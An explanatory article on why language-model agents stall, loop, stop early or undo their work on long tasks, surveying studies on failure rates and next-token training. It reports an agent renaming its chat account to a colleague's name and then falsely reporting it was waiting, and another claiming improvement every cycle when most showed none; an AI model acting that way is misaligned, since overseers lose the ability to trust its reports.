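# Why language models lose progress on long tasks while their output stays fluent

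## What does it mean to lose progress while staying fluent?

A language model run as an agent reads a task, then repeatedly calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and chooses the next action, often with no person involved between steps. On long tasks, an agent sometimes stops making progress while its output stays as well formed as before. Armin Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes a case at Funnel, which runs an agent over its internal business data. The agent sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. Every call succeeded, but the repeats added nothing.

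Catovic can explain one of the two runs. The model was trying to get more data from a tool that only showed a preview of 20 rows, so it sent the query again and got the preview again. He gives no cause for the other run. The model was GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, and Funnel was comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by randomly assigning tasks to each. GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per call against 18.1 for Opus, but it made about 19 tool calls per task against 11 and was 14% slower over whole tasks. Catovic attributes this only partly to the model. Some of Funnel's saved instructions named tables that did not exist, some tools had ambiguous descriptions, and no safeguard blocked repeated calls. Opus got past most of these problems, though, so the choice of model clearly mattered too.

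### How a model writes and an agent acts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output, so a mistaken sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

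The probabilities come from next-token training. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each token that actually came next in a very large body of existing text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. During this training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own guesses. Further training usually follows, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for what its own output achieves rather than for matching existing text.

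Picking a token from the probabilities leaves room for choice, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model first computes a score *u* for each token. The software divides the scores by the temperature τ before it turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ(j) exp(u(j)/τ)

At τ = 1 this gives the figures above, and at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As τ approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it is deterministic, so the same context always produces the same continuation. Jurafsky and Martin add that the resulting text is often generic and repetitive, which is why developers of large models mostly avoid greedy decoding.

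The context is the text the model can read when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* treats it as a limited resource, because every model has a maximum context length and recalls details less accurately as the context fills. Information outside the context can affect the next token only if the model learned it in training.

An agent runs this generator in a loop. The model writes text that includes a tool call in a fixed format. Ordinary software, called the harness, runs the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where the software stores the state of the work and when the run may stop. Nothing in this loop requires the task to advance. The harness will run a query for the 254th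 time just as it ran it the first time, unless someone has written a rule against it.

A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions and their results. On a long run, the trajectory outgrows the context, and the harness has to drop or summarise older material. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the complete log outside the context because it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. So a fact can be in the log even though the model can't see it.

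### Fluency and progress are separate quantities

Fluency here means that the text is grammatical, relevant and locally consistent, or that the actions are well formed. A reader can judge fluency from the text. Task progress is a change in the state of the work that reduces what remains to be done, so a reader has to know that state to judge progress.

A made-up example shows how a model can lose progress while staying fluent. A company's monthly sales export leaves out the last day of each month. The agent's task is to fix the export and get the tests to pass, so at the start it has to find the fault, correct it and get a passing test run.

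| Step | What the agent writes and does | Result | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll start by finding where the export sets its date range." Opens the file. | The file, with a comparison that excludes the final day | Correct the line; get a passing test run |
| 2 | "The comparison drops the last day, so I'll change it." Edits the line. | File saved | Get a passing test run |
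| 3 | "Now I'll run the tests to confirm the fix." Runs the tests. | Error: the test database is not running | Start the database; get a passing test run |
| 4 | "Before going further, I'll review the change." Opens the file again. | The corrected line | Start the database; get a passing test run |
| 5 | "The logic looks right. I'll check how it handles edge cases." Searches the file for date comparisons. | The same corrected line | Start the database; get a passing test run |

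The agent's sentences are equally good in all five rows, and a reader who saw only those would find nothing to mark the point where the work stopped. The tool results are misleading as well. The one failed call, at step 3, did something for the task, because the database had been down all along and now the agent has the information it needs to start it. The two calls after it succeeded and changed nothing. (The "state of the work" has to include what the agent has found out and can still use. Otherwise reading a file could never count as progress.)

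Real runs have the same structure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells one from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The status reports would have been sensible if the message had gone to the right person, so examining their wording would not reveal the problem.

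Some experiments score a model's work separately from its account of that work. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), Chen, Fang and colleagues placed models in simulated houses, where they saw only camera images, got no signal that an action had worked and had to end each episode with a report. Software then compared the report with the hidden state of the house. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought the house into the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao both reached that state and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, and InternVL in only 17.4%. The accuracy of a closing report is a narrower measure than fluency, but these results show that two models can complete about the same share of tasks and differ widely in how accurately they report what they did.

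An agent can also report progress it hasn't made. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent revise a piece of work repeatedly and measured its actual success with simulated users hidden from the agent. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. This was a small pilot with a single agent, so the percentage may not carry over to other systems. Whatever the percentage, nobody could use the agent's claims to tell which cycles helped, because it claimed an improvement every time.

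### Stalls, loops, wrong results and early stops

A stall is a stretch of a run in which output continues but task progress does not. Steps 4 and 5 in the table are a short stall. Stalls need not involve exact repetition. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) show a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one, that kept issuing slightly different versions of a web search that had already failed. A run reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, is harder to classify. On one task in a coding benchmark by the data company Snowflake, GLM-5.2 made 411 tool calls in 24 minutes, checking such things as row counts and missing values. Part of that time was progress if some of the checks turned up problems that the agent went on to fix, but the number of calls doesn't show whether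 that happened.

Taken literally, the definition also covers an agent that has already finished and keeps going. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that this is common among coding agents. Across its core settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in solved runs came after the first correct patch. The agents spent most of those steps on verification and exploration, which is reasonable when they cannot know the patch is correct, but later edits sometimes broke the fix.

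A loop is a stall in which the model repeats earlier text, or repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. Funnel's agent was in a loop of actions. The condition about the result matters because an agent that checks a queue every minute may have good reason to repeat itself if the queue changes. *DeLoop* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition. The clearest case of a text loop is a failed run in *OpenResearcher* (2026). The agent spent 71 turns announcing that it would search without doing so. It made one real search at turn 72, dismissed the result as irrelevant, and produced 28 more empty turns until its budget of 100 ran out.

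An agent can also work steadily and produce a wrong result, which is a different failure from stalling. An engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The finished application looked about right, but when the engineer tried to play a game in it, the characters appeared on screen and did not respond to input because the code connecting them to the game was broken. Nothing in the engineer's account suggests that the agent stalled. It built a lot of working software around a broken central part, so a detector of idle steps would not have caught the problem.

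Finally, an agent can stop too early. In one example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the model qwen3.7-max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It wrote down a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then announced that it was ready for the next instruction without having run an experiment. Anthropic's engineers saw a milder form in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work as it neared its context limit. According to Anthropic, the behaviour was gone in Opus 4.5 under the same harness, so it isn't a fixed feature of language models. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents by the changes they make to a system's state, also lists early termination and endless looping as separate errors. The distinction matters in practice because a harness that cuts runs off quickly will shorten stalls but cause more early stops, while one that always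 tells the agent to continue will reduce early stops but lengthen stalls.

### A long run is not a long task

The number of steps in a trajectory is a poor measure of how long the task was. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an agent which spends 50 actions failing at a simple job has not taken on a long task. They define a task's horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, however many a particular agent uses. Wang, Wen and colleagues also distinguish the horizon a task requires from the one a run realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation run. Funnel's 254 queries are a measure of realised horizon.

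If runs with longer logs fail more often, part of the reason may be that failure makes the logs longer. Fixing the horizon before the run avoids this problem. Horizon also differs from context length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes long-horizon tasks from long-context models, and notes that a task with hundreds of dependent steps can fit in a short context if the harness keeps summarising.

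### The candidate causes

Even with the horizon properly fixed, longer tasks can fail more often for several reasons. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates three: more steps give ordinary errors more chances to occur, longer tasks may contain harder individual decisions, and earlier steps may make later ones harder. Faults in the surrounding software can produce the same symptoms, as Funnel's 20-row preview did.

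The more specific proposals concern the model and its context, and several could be true at once. Next-token training may reward a plausible continuation whether or not it moves a task forward. Small errors may compound, so that a long series of dependent steps fails even though each step usually succeeds. A model's own mistakes in the context may raise its error rate on later steps, which researchers call self-conditioning. Each copy of a repeated sentence may make another copy more likely. The record of finished work may drop out of the context, or stay there without affecting the next action, so that the agent repeats the work. The model may also choose each step because it looks good at that moment, with too little regard for where it leads.

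## How often do agents stall on long tasks?

The best models of late 2026 finish tasks that take a person days. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released its newest measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured figure in January at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5.

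These figures count successes, and there is no equally standard figure for stalls. Estimates have to come from studies that examined failed runs, and most of those studies used models from 2025. In the most usable one, which covers a large set of coding runs, about 8% of all runs showed one form of stall. Such figures depend heavily on the model, the task and what the researchers counted.

### What a 50% time horizon measures

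A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs the agent six times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the logarithm of the task's length *t*, which comes to

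p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because *p* is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*.

So a time horizon is a difficulty rating. It doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure how many dependent steps a task has. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

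The highest time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lengthening tasks by the same factor also doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

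The bigger limitation for measuring stalls is that the curve counts every run as either a success or a failure. An agent that repeats one query until its budget runs out gets the same zero as an agent that submits a broken program. METR gives more detail for GPT-5, whose time horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were evidently repeatable rather than bad luck, but we can't tell from these results whether it stalled or gave wrong answers.

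METR's usual tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. The November results were weaker on work that needs judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. Frontier models therefore still fall short on some long tasks, though an agent can produce substandard work without stalling.

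### What happens when the same task gets longer

Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark on their definition of a task's horizon as the fewest actions needed to complete it. They ran agents on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms, and collected over 3,100 trajectories. The main results come from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

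The researchers started with short tasks and gradually lengthened them. For the website and operating-system tasks, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, so that later failures couldn't be due to an impossible starting task. One way to lengthen a task is to insert steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before a file change, and another is to join several independent tasks into one request. The horizon of a joined task is the sum of its parts' horizons, plus some extra actions for switching between parts and checking that earlier work is still in place.

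Success held steady or slipped slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Website tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. Past the drop, the two models did about equally badly in those three domains. The paper gives exact success rates for the robot tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Models | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
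|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

These dramatic falls aren't evidence of stalling. In the robot domain, the model wrote its whole plan at once as a list of moves, which the simulator then carried out. The model got no intermediate results and took no further turns, so it couldn't stall. It got worse at writing a correct plan for moving a few cubes. The website and operating-system agents did work step by step, so their curves are more relevant here.

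Wang and colleagues then sorted the failures by cause into seven types, which they grouped into risks that arise during a run ("process") and limitations of the agent's design ("design").

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A page, file or object changes, or an action fails, and the agent doesn't notice | Process |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent misses a condition in it | Process |
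| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | Process |
| History error accumulation | Later steps repeat an early mistake or build on it | Process |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | Design |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying something it learned or was told earlier, even if the text is still in its context | Design |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs has dropped out of its context | Design |

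Process failures made up 72.5% of failures and design failures 27.5%. The paper concludes that planning and memory problems dominate as tasks get longer, and that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix them. The split only weakly supports this, because the 72.5% includes misread instructions and slow-loading pages as well as planning errors, and two of the three types of design failure concern memory. It's also unclear how many failures the percentages cover, because the paper describes the 3,100 trajectories as the total in one place and as the failed ones in another.

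A language model sorted the traces into categories. The researchers checked it against one human annotator on 40 traces and found agreement of 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators who labelled 40 traces independently reached only 0.61 with each other. The model's higher agreement with a single annotator may mean that it picked up that person's reading of the categories. Forty traces is also a small sample for checking a model that labelled thousands across four domains.

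None of the seven types is "stall", and a stall could come under several of them. In one of the paper's example traces, a shopping agent had to report the total of the latest cancelled order. It twice opened the order page and then left for the video games category. At step 32 it correctly stated the total, $365.42, and wrote that it would report the figure after visiting video games. It reached its limit of 60 steps without reporting anything. According to the paper's appendix, the authors built their short examples to illustrate known failure patterns, so the trace shows one form a stall can take but isn't evidence of how common stalls are.

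### A story can stay consistent and go nowhere

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and progress separately on the same runs. One model narrates an interactive story based on a film synopsis. A second model plays one of the characters and tries to break the story, for example by rushing to a later scene. After every turn, a third model, the auditor, compares the narration with a list of established facts and a set of plot rules, and tracks which steps of the original plot have happened. The run ends at the first confirmed contradiction, when the story has met all its required goals, or after 100 turns. Each of six models narrated 100 stories. The last column below is the average share of the plot completed divided by the average number of turns.

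| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Percentage points of plot per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 9.94% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 10.57% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.76 | 13.16% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 15.40% | 0.97 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 12.07% | 1.53 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 10.26% | 3.56 |

GPT-5.2 lasted the most turns but covered the least plot. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered one and a half times as much in less than half the turns. Across every model compared, the longer a model lasted, the less plot it covered per turn.

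Ma and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek pushes the plot forward while GPT-5.2 keeps a cautious pace. The benchmark's rules also favor caution, because every new event adds facts that later narration can contradict, and a single contradiction ends the run. A narrator that keeps describing the room and answering the player's questions has much less to get wrong, and each of its turns can still be fluent and consistent. Kimi-K2.5 covered 10% of the plot in under three turns, which suggests that the opening steps are easy. If so, the models that lasted longest may have made little progress in the plot after the beginning.

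A hostile player could account for some of this, so the researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative one. Its average run went from 22 turns to 46, but the plot completed only rose from 16.6% to 21.5%. (Both figures come from a different auditor than the table's.) The number of runs that reached the 100-turn limit without a contradiction rose from 3 in 100 to 19 in 100, and none of those 19 had met all the story's goals. That is close to a stall rate for a small model from 2024, but it is probably an overestimate, because some of those runs may have been progressing slowly. The published averages don't show whether the plot was still advancing at turn 90.

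The plot scores also depend on the auditor. With three auditors, GPT-4o-mini's score ranged from 7.7% to 16.6%, a wider gap than between any two models in the table. The table uses one auditor throughout, so its ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Repeated actions and lost goals

An agent's range of actions is easier to measure than its progress. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOdyssey*, had agents play newly generated text games for up to 500 steps. They scored the variety of an agent's recent actions with a normalised entropy:

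AD = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log N

Here *N* is the number of available actions and p(i) is the share of recent steps on which the agent chose action *i*. The score is 1 if the agent uses every action equally often and 0 if it uses only one. In a game with 20 actions, an agent that alternates evenly between two of them scores about 0.23.

For two kinds of agent, variety fell sharply at about the point where the game score levelled off. One kept only its most recent steps in context, and the other updated its own parameters as it played. An agent built on GPT-5 that kept its full history did better, and its variety declined but never collapsed. It came first in all six games, completing 47.7% of the main quest on average, compared with 19.3% to 30.0% for the other three agents. But its results varied widely between games. It finished one in 192 steps and completed only 3 of 24 stages in another,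 which was the game in which the researchers had tracked its variety.

Low variety is a useful warning sign, but some goals, such as collecting five logs, call for repetition, and high variety doesn't guarantee progress.

Zhang and colleagues also read through the runs. Agents kept trying to enter restricted areas during combat after error messages told them they couldn't. Even agents with the full history did this, though the same correction appeared several times in their context. Agents also completed small goals and then failed to return to the main one, which is harder to spot because each small goal looks like an achievement. The researchers don't say what share of runs had either problem. They also tested newer models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, still trailed human players.

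*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of systems made of several cooperating agents into 14 types. Step repetition made up roughly a sixth of the labelled failures, but this isn't a stall rate because it is a share of failures rather than of runs. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine business through a long stretch of orders, deliveries and daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, sometimes by entering loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear relation to when the context filled up. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, ranks models by how much money they have after a simulated year. A higher balance could come from fewer stalls or from better bargaining with suppliers.

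### Coding agents that undo their own work

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best basis for a stall rate because it reports enough counts to calculate one. It analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models working on real software issues. Each issue had a reference patch, the change that human developers had made to fix it, so the researchers could check whether an agent had opened the right files, looked at the right functions and edited them.

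Agents that failed had usually found the right place in the code, though this depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects, the five stronger models edited at least half of the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs under two of the three harnesses, but still submitted patches that didn't work. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, GPT-5 reached the right functions in only 31% of its failures under the SWE-Agent harness, and more often missed the relevant functions altogether.

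Kim and colleagues then looked more closely at 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified, all from SWE-Agent, in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them the agent abandoned or broke its own earlier progress, which they call coherence collapse. It takes two forms:

- In "confused thrashing" (29.1%), the agent edits the right file at least three times and none of those edits survives into the final patch.
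- In "near-correct corrupted" runs (10.6%), the agent writes something close to the reference patch and a later edit overwrites or damages it.

Thrashing is close to a stall as defined here. The agent keeps editing without getting the code any closer to a fix, although the agent may have learned something from the failed attempts. The corrupted runs are worse than stalls because the agent undoes its own progress. In five of them, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and then destroyed it. All five patches passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

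Seven models attempted 500 issues each under SWE-Agent, for a total of 3,500 runs. Thrashing occurred in 266 runs (about 8%), and coherence collapse of either form occurred in 363 (about 10%). For GPT-5 alone, the published percentages imply around 35 collapses in 500 runs, or 7%. These rough figures probably understate stalling, because they leave out successful runs that stalled for a while and recovered, failed runs in which the agent circled without finding the right functions, and runs that the software couldn't parse. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-5, so 7% is not a reliable estimate for a model of December 2026.

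The classification also has weaknesses. It sorts runs into categories by fixed thresholds, and it would count a correct fix in a different place from the reference as a failure to find the right code. A second author labelled 100 of the failures and agreed well with the automatic rule on the broad categories (kappa = 0.80).

Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of these failures among the shortest quarter of trajectories and 63.7% among the longest. Nearly all of the increase comes from thrashing, which requires at least three edits, and every extra attempt makes the trajectory longer. The increase therefore doesn't show that long runs make agents lose track of the task. Corruption of a nearly correct patch was about equally common at every length, which is evidence against the idea that agents overwrite good patches simply because their context has grown long.

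### From a label to a cause

A label such as "memory limitation" records a judge's interpretation of a trace, and HORIZON explains two similar traces differently. It classes the shopping agent that knew the order total and kept leaving for video games as a case of history error accumulation. Another trace shows almost the same behaviour, with the same $365.42, but the commentary attributes it to the agent no longer retaining what it had read. The agent would make the same clicks whether it had failed to use the information or failed to keep it. Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know which happened, since a larger memory would only help an agent that had failed to keep the information.

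In an experiment that came close to changing only the model's memory, Ma and colleagues added HiAgent, a system that summarises earlier parts of a run, to GPT-4o-mini and had it narrate the same 100 stories to the hostile player. If poor records were holding the story back, better ones should have moved it forward. Runs did get longer, from 22 turns on average to 30, and more consistent, with the share that broke a plot rule falling from 26% to 4%. But the model got no further through the story. The plot completed went from 16.6% to 15.7%, and the number of stories that met all their goals fell from two to none. The narrator also ignored the player's actions in 38% of runs, up from 13%, probably because the summaries had dropped the details of what the player did.

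## Why does next-token training secure fluency better than progress?

Better records did not help GPT-4o-mini get further through its stories, so missing information probably wasn't the main obstacle. Models may learn to write well more easily than they learn to move a task forward. There are good reasons to expect this from next-token training, but the best-known experiment on the question uses a small artificial puzzle, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

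### What the loss counts

For a text made of tokens x(1) to x(T), the loss in next-token training is

L = −Σ(t) log p( x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1) )

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, and the loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token adds 0 nats to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5.

Every token has the same weight in this sum, though few tokens decide whether a task advances. Suppose each step of a task takes 200 tokens, and one of them chooses the action, for example by naming the file to edit. If the model's probability for the right choice falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss on that token rises from 0.010 to 0.105 nats. Averaged over the step, the increase is about 0.0005 nats per token, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. Raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens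 by about one part in 2,000 would cancel it out. But the chance of making 20 right choices in a row falls from 82% to 12%. This assumes that any wrong choice makes the task fail, so an agent that can notice and undo a mistake will do better.

Training does push up the model's score for a decisive token. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so a token at 0.90 gets ten times the push of one at 0.99. But many tokens in ordinary prose have much lower probabilities simply because several words would have worked equally well, such as "fix", "change" or "correct". Over many texts, the pushes from these tokens largely cancel out, but they add noise that can hide the signal from a rare decisive token.

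The loss also treats every departure from the original text as an error, even a good paraphrase. Iyer, Somani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Tokens* that this biases models toward surface form and away from meaning. Computation, like the loss, is spread evenly across tokens. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* that a standard model makes one pass through its network for each token, however hard the token is.

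A model's loss can improve while its chance of success falls. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task and tested them by drawing several answers and keeping the best. The models kept getting closer to the training distribution on average, but their chance of producing a correct answer among those drawn sometimes fell.

### Why fluency is easier to learn

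The cues for fluent text are mostly nearby. A verb has to agree with a subject a few words back, and a tool call has to close the bracket it opened. Almost every training text gives practice at this. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It measured how much the computation before a token revealed about later tokens in small models. On text generated from an artificial grammar, the amount dropped quickly with distance. On path-finding puzzles it persisted, even in models with ordinary next-token training, so the training doesn't prevent a model from representing what comes later.

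Progress depends on information that is further back in the text or missing from it. In the sales-export example, the agent wrote "The logic looks right. I'll check how it handles edge cases." The second sentence follows naturally from the first, and sentences like it are common in code reviews. It was a bad choice only because the test database was down, as an error two steps earlier had shown. Existing text often leaves out this kind of information. A finished program rarely records which commands failed during its development, or what its author knew when deciding what to try next. A model trained on the program is therefore given the outcome of those decisions without the situation that made them right.

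This argument is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can mark all the tokens that matter. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) avoided this problem by designing a task in which exactly one token requires a real decision.

### The star graph

Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out of a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections between nodes, then the start node, which is always the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal.

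For example, a graph might have the arms 7→3→9→4 and 7→8→1→6, with 6 as the goal. The model might read the connections in the order 1→6, 7→3, 9→4, 8→1, 3→9, 7→8, and it should answer 7, 8, 1, 6. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 8. A simple way to choose correctly is to start at 6 and trace the connections backward to the centre, 7.

With next-token training, a model can learn to predict most of the path without learning this method. When it has to predict 1, it is given the true earlier nodes, 7 and 8, so it can look up the connection that begins with 8 without using the goal. The same lookup then gives 6 from 1. The lookup fails only for the first node after the centre, because two connections begin with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

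Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer train it to use the backward method. Only the first node still does, and it gives little guidance. To predict it properly, the model has to chain several backward lookups. If one lookup is wrong, the chain ends somewhere arbitrary and the prediction is no better than a guess, so learning part of the method doesn't reduce the loss. With C candidate operations for each of *l* lookups, training may have to search through C^l combinations.

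The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs at a time and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, which dates from 2019, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three did about as well as picking an arm at random. These are the results for GPT-2 large, along with two changes to the training:

| Graph (arm lengths include the centre) | Standard training | Path written in reverse | Earlier nodes hidden |
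|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Further tests supported the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed its arm to the end at least 96% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not that arm led to the goal. Given the correct first node, a small model could follow arms of up to 40 nodes with few mistakes, so the failure wasn't a build-up of small errors. When models wrote the path from goal to start, every step became a simple lookup and accuracy was close to perfect.

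The star graph is also an extreme case of the arithmetic above. A model that guesses evenly between two arms of 20 nodes and then follows its chosen arm perfectly has an average loss of less than 0.04 nats per node after the centre, but it fails half the time. Every connection it writes exists in the graph, so the error is visible only at the last node. This is a wrong result rather than a stall, but it shows how training can teach a model to produce locally correct output without teaching it to make the one choice that the task depends on correctly.

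Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether this failure occurs in ordinary text generation, and they didn't test very large models. They suggest, without testing it, that a model trained on novels might have the same trouble with plot twists, because a twist is easy to predict after reading the backstory that sets it up but hard to plan in advance.

### Predicting several tokens at once

If the shortcut depends on seeing the true earlier nodes, hiding them should remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with copies of a meaningless token, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and the goal. GPT-2 large now solved graphs with up to ten short arms (right-hand column of the table), and it learned the later nodes first, as you would expect if it was working backward. But it scored zero on the longest arms and on the 20-arm graph.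 The small transformer solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of these failures the model couldn't even fit its training examples, so hiding the nodes had removed the shortcut but left a task too hard to learn.

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still reads the true text so far, but extra output layers also predict tokens further ahead:

L = −Σ(t) Σ(k = 1 to K) log p(k)( x(t+k) | x(1), …, x(t) )

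With K = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. A larger K makes the shortcut less useful, because predicting two nodes ahead takes more than one lookup. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token training on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had, while models that predicted one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both kinds wrote one token at a time during testing, so the difference came from training. In the paper's simplified two-layer model, the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to find the goal, and the second layer learns to trace the path back from it.

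The benefit varied a lot between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model has to find true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, where it has to reach a target number by combining given numbers, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Predicting a few more tokens doesn't help much if the important information is further away. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that multi-token prediction failed on star graphs with arms of six and eight nodes. Even four extra predictions weren't enough for the eight-node arms. The longer arms probably explain why this result differs from Huang and colleagues' perfect score. Mahajan and colleagues got perfect accuracy at both lengths by training the model to predict which nodes would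 appear in the rest of the path, but not their order.

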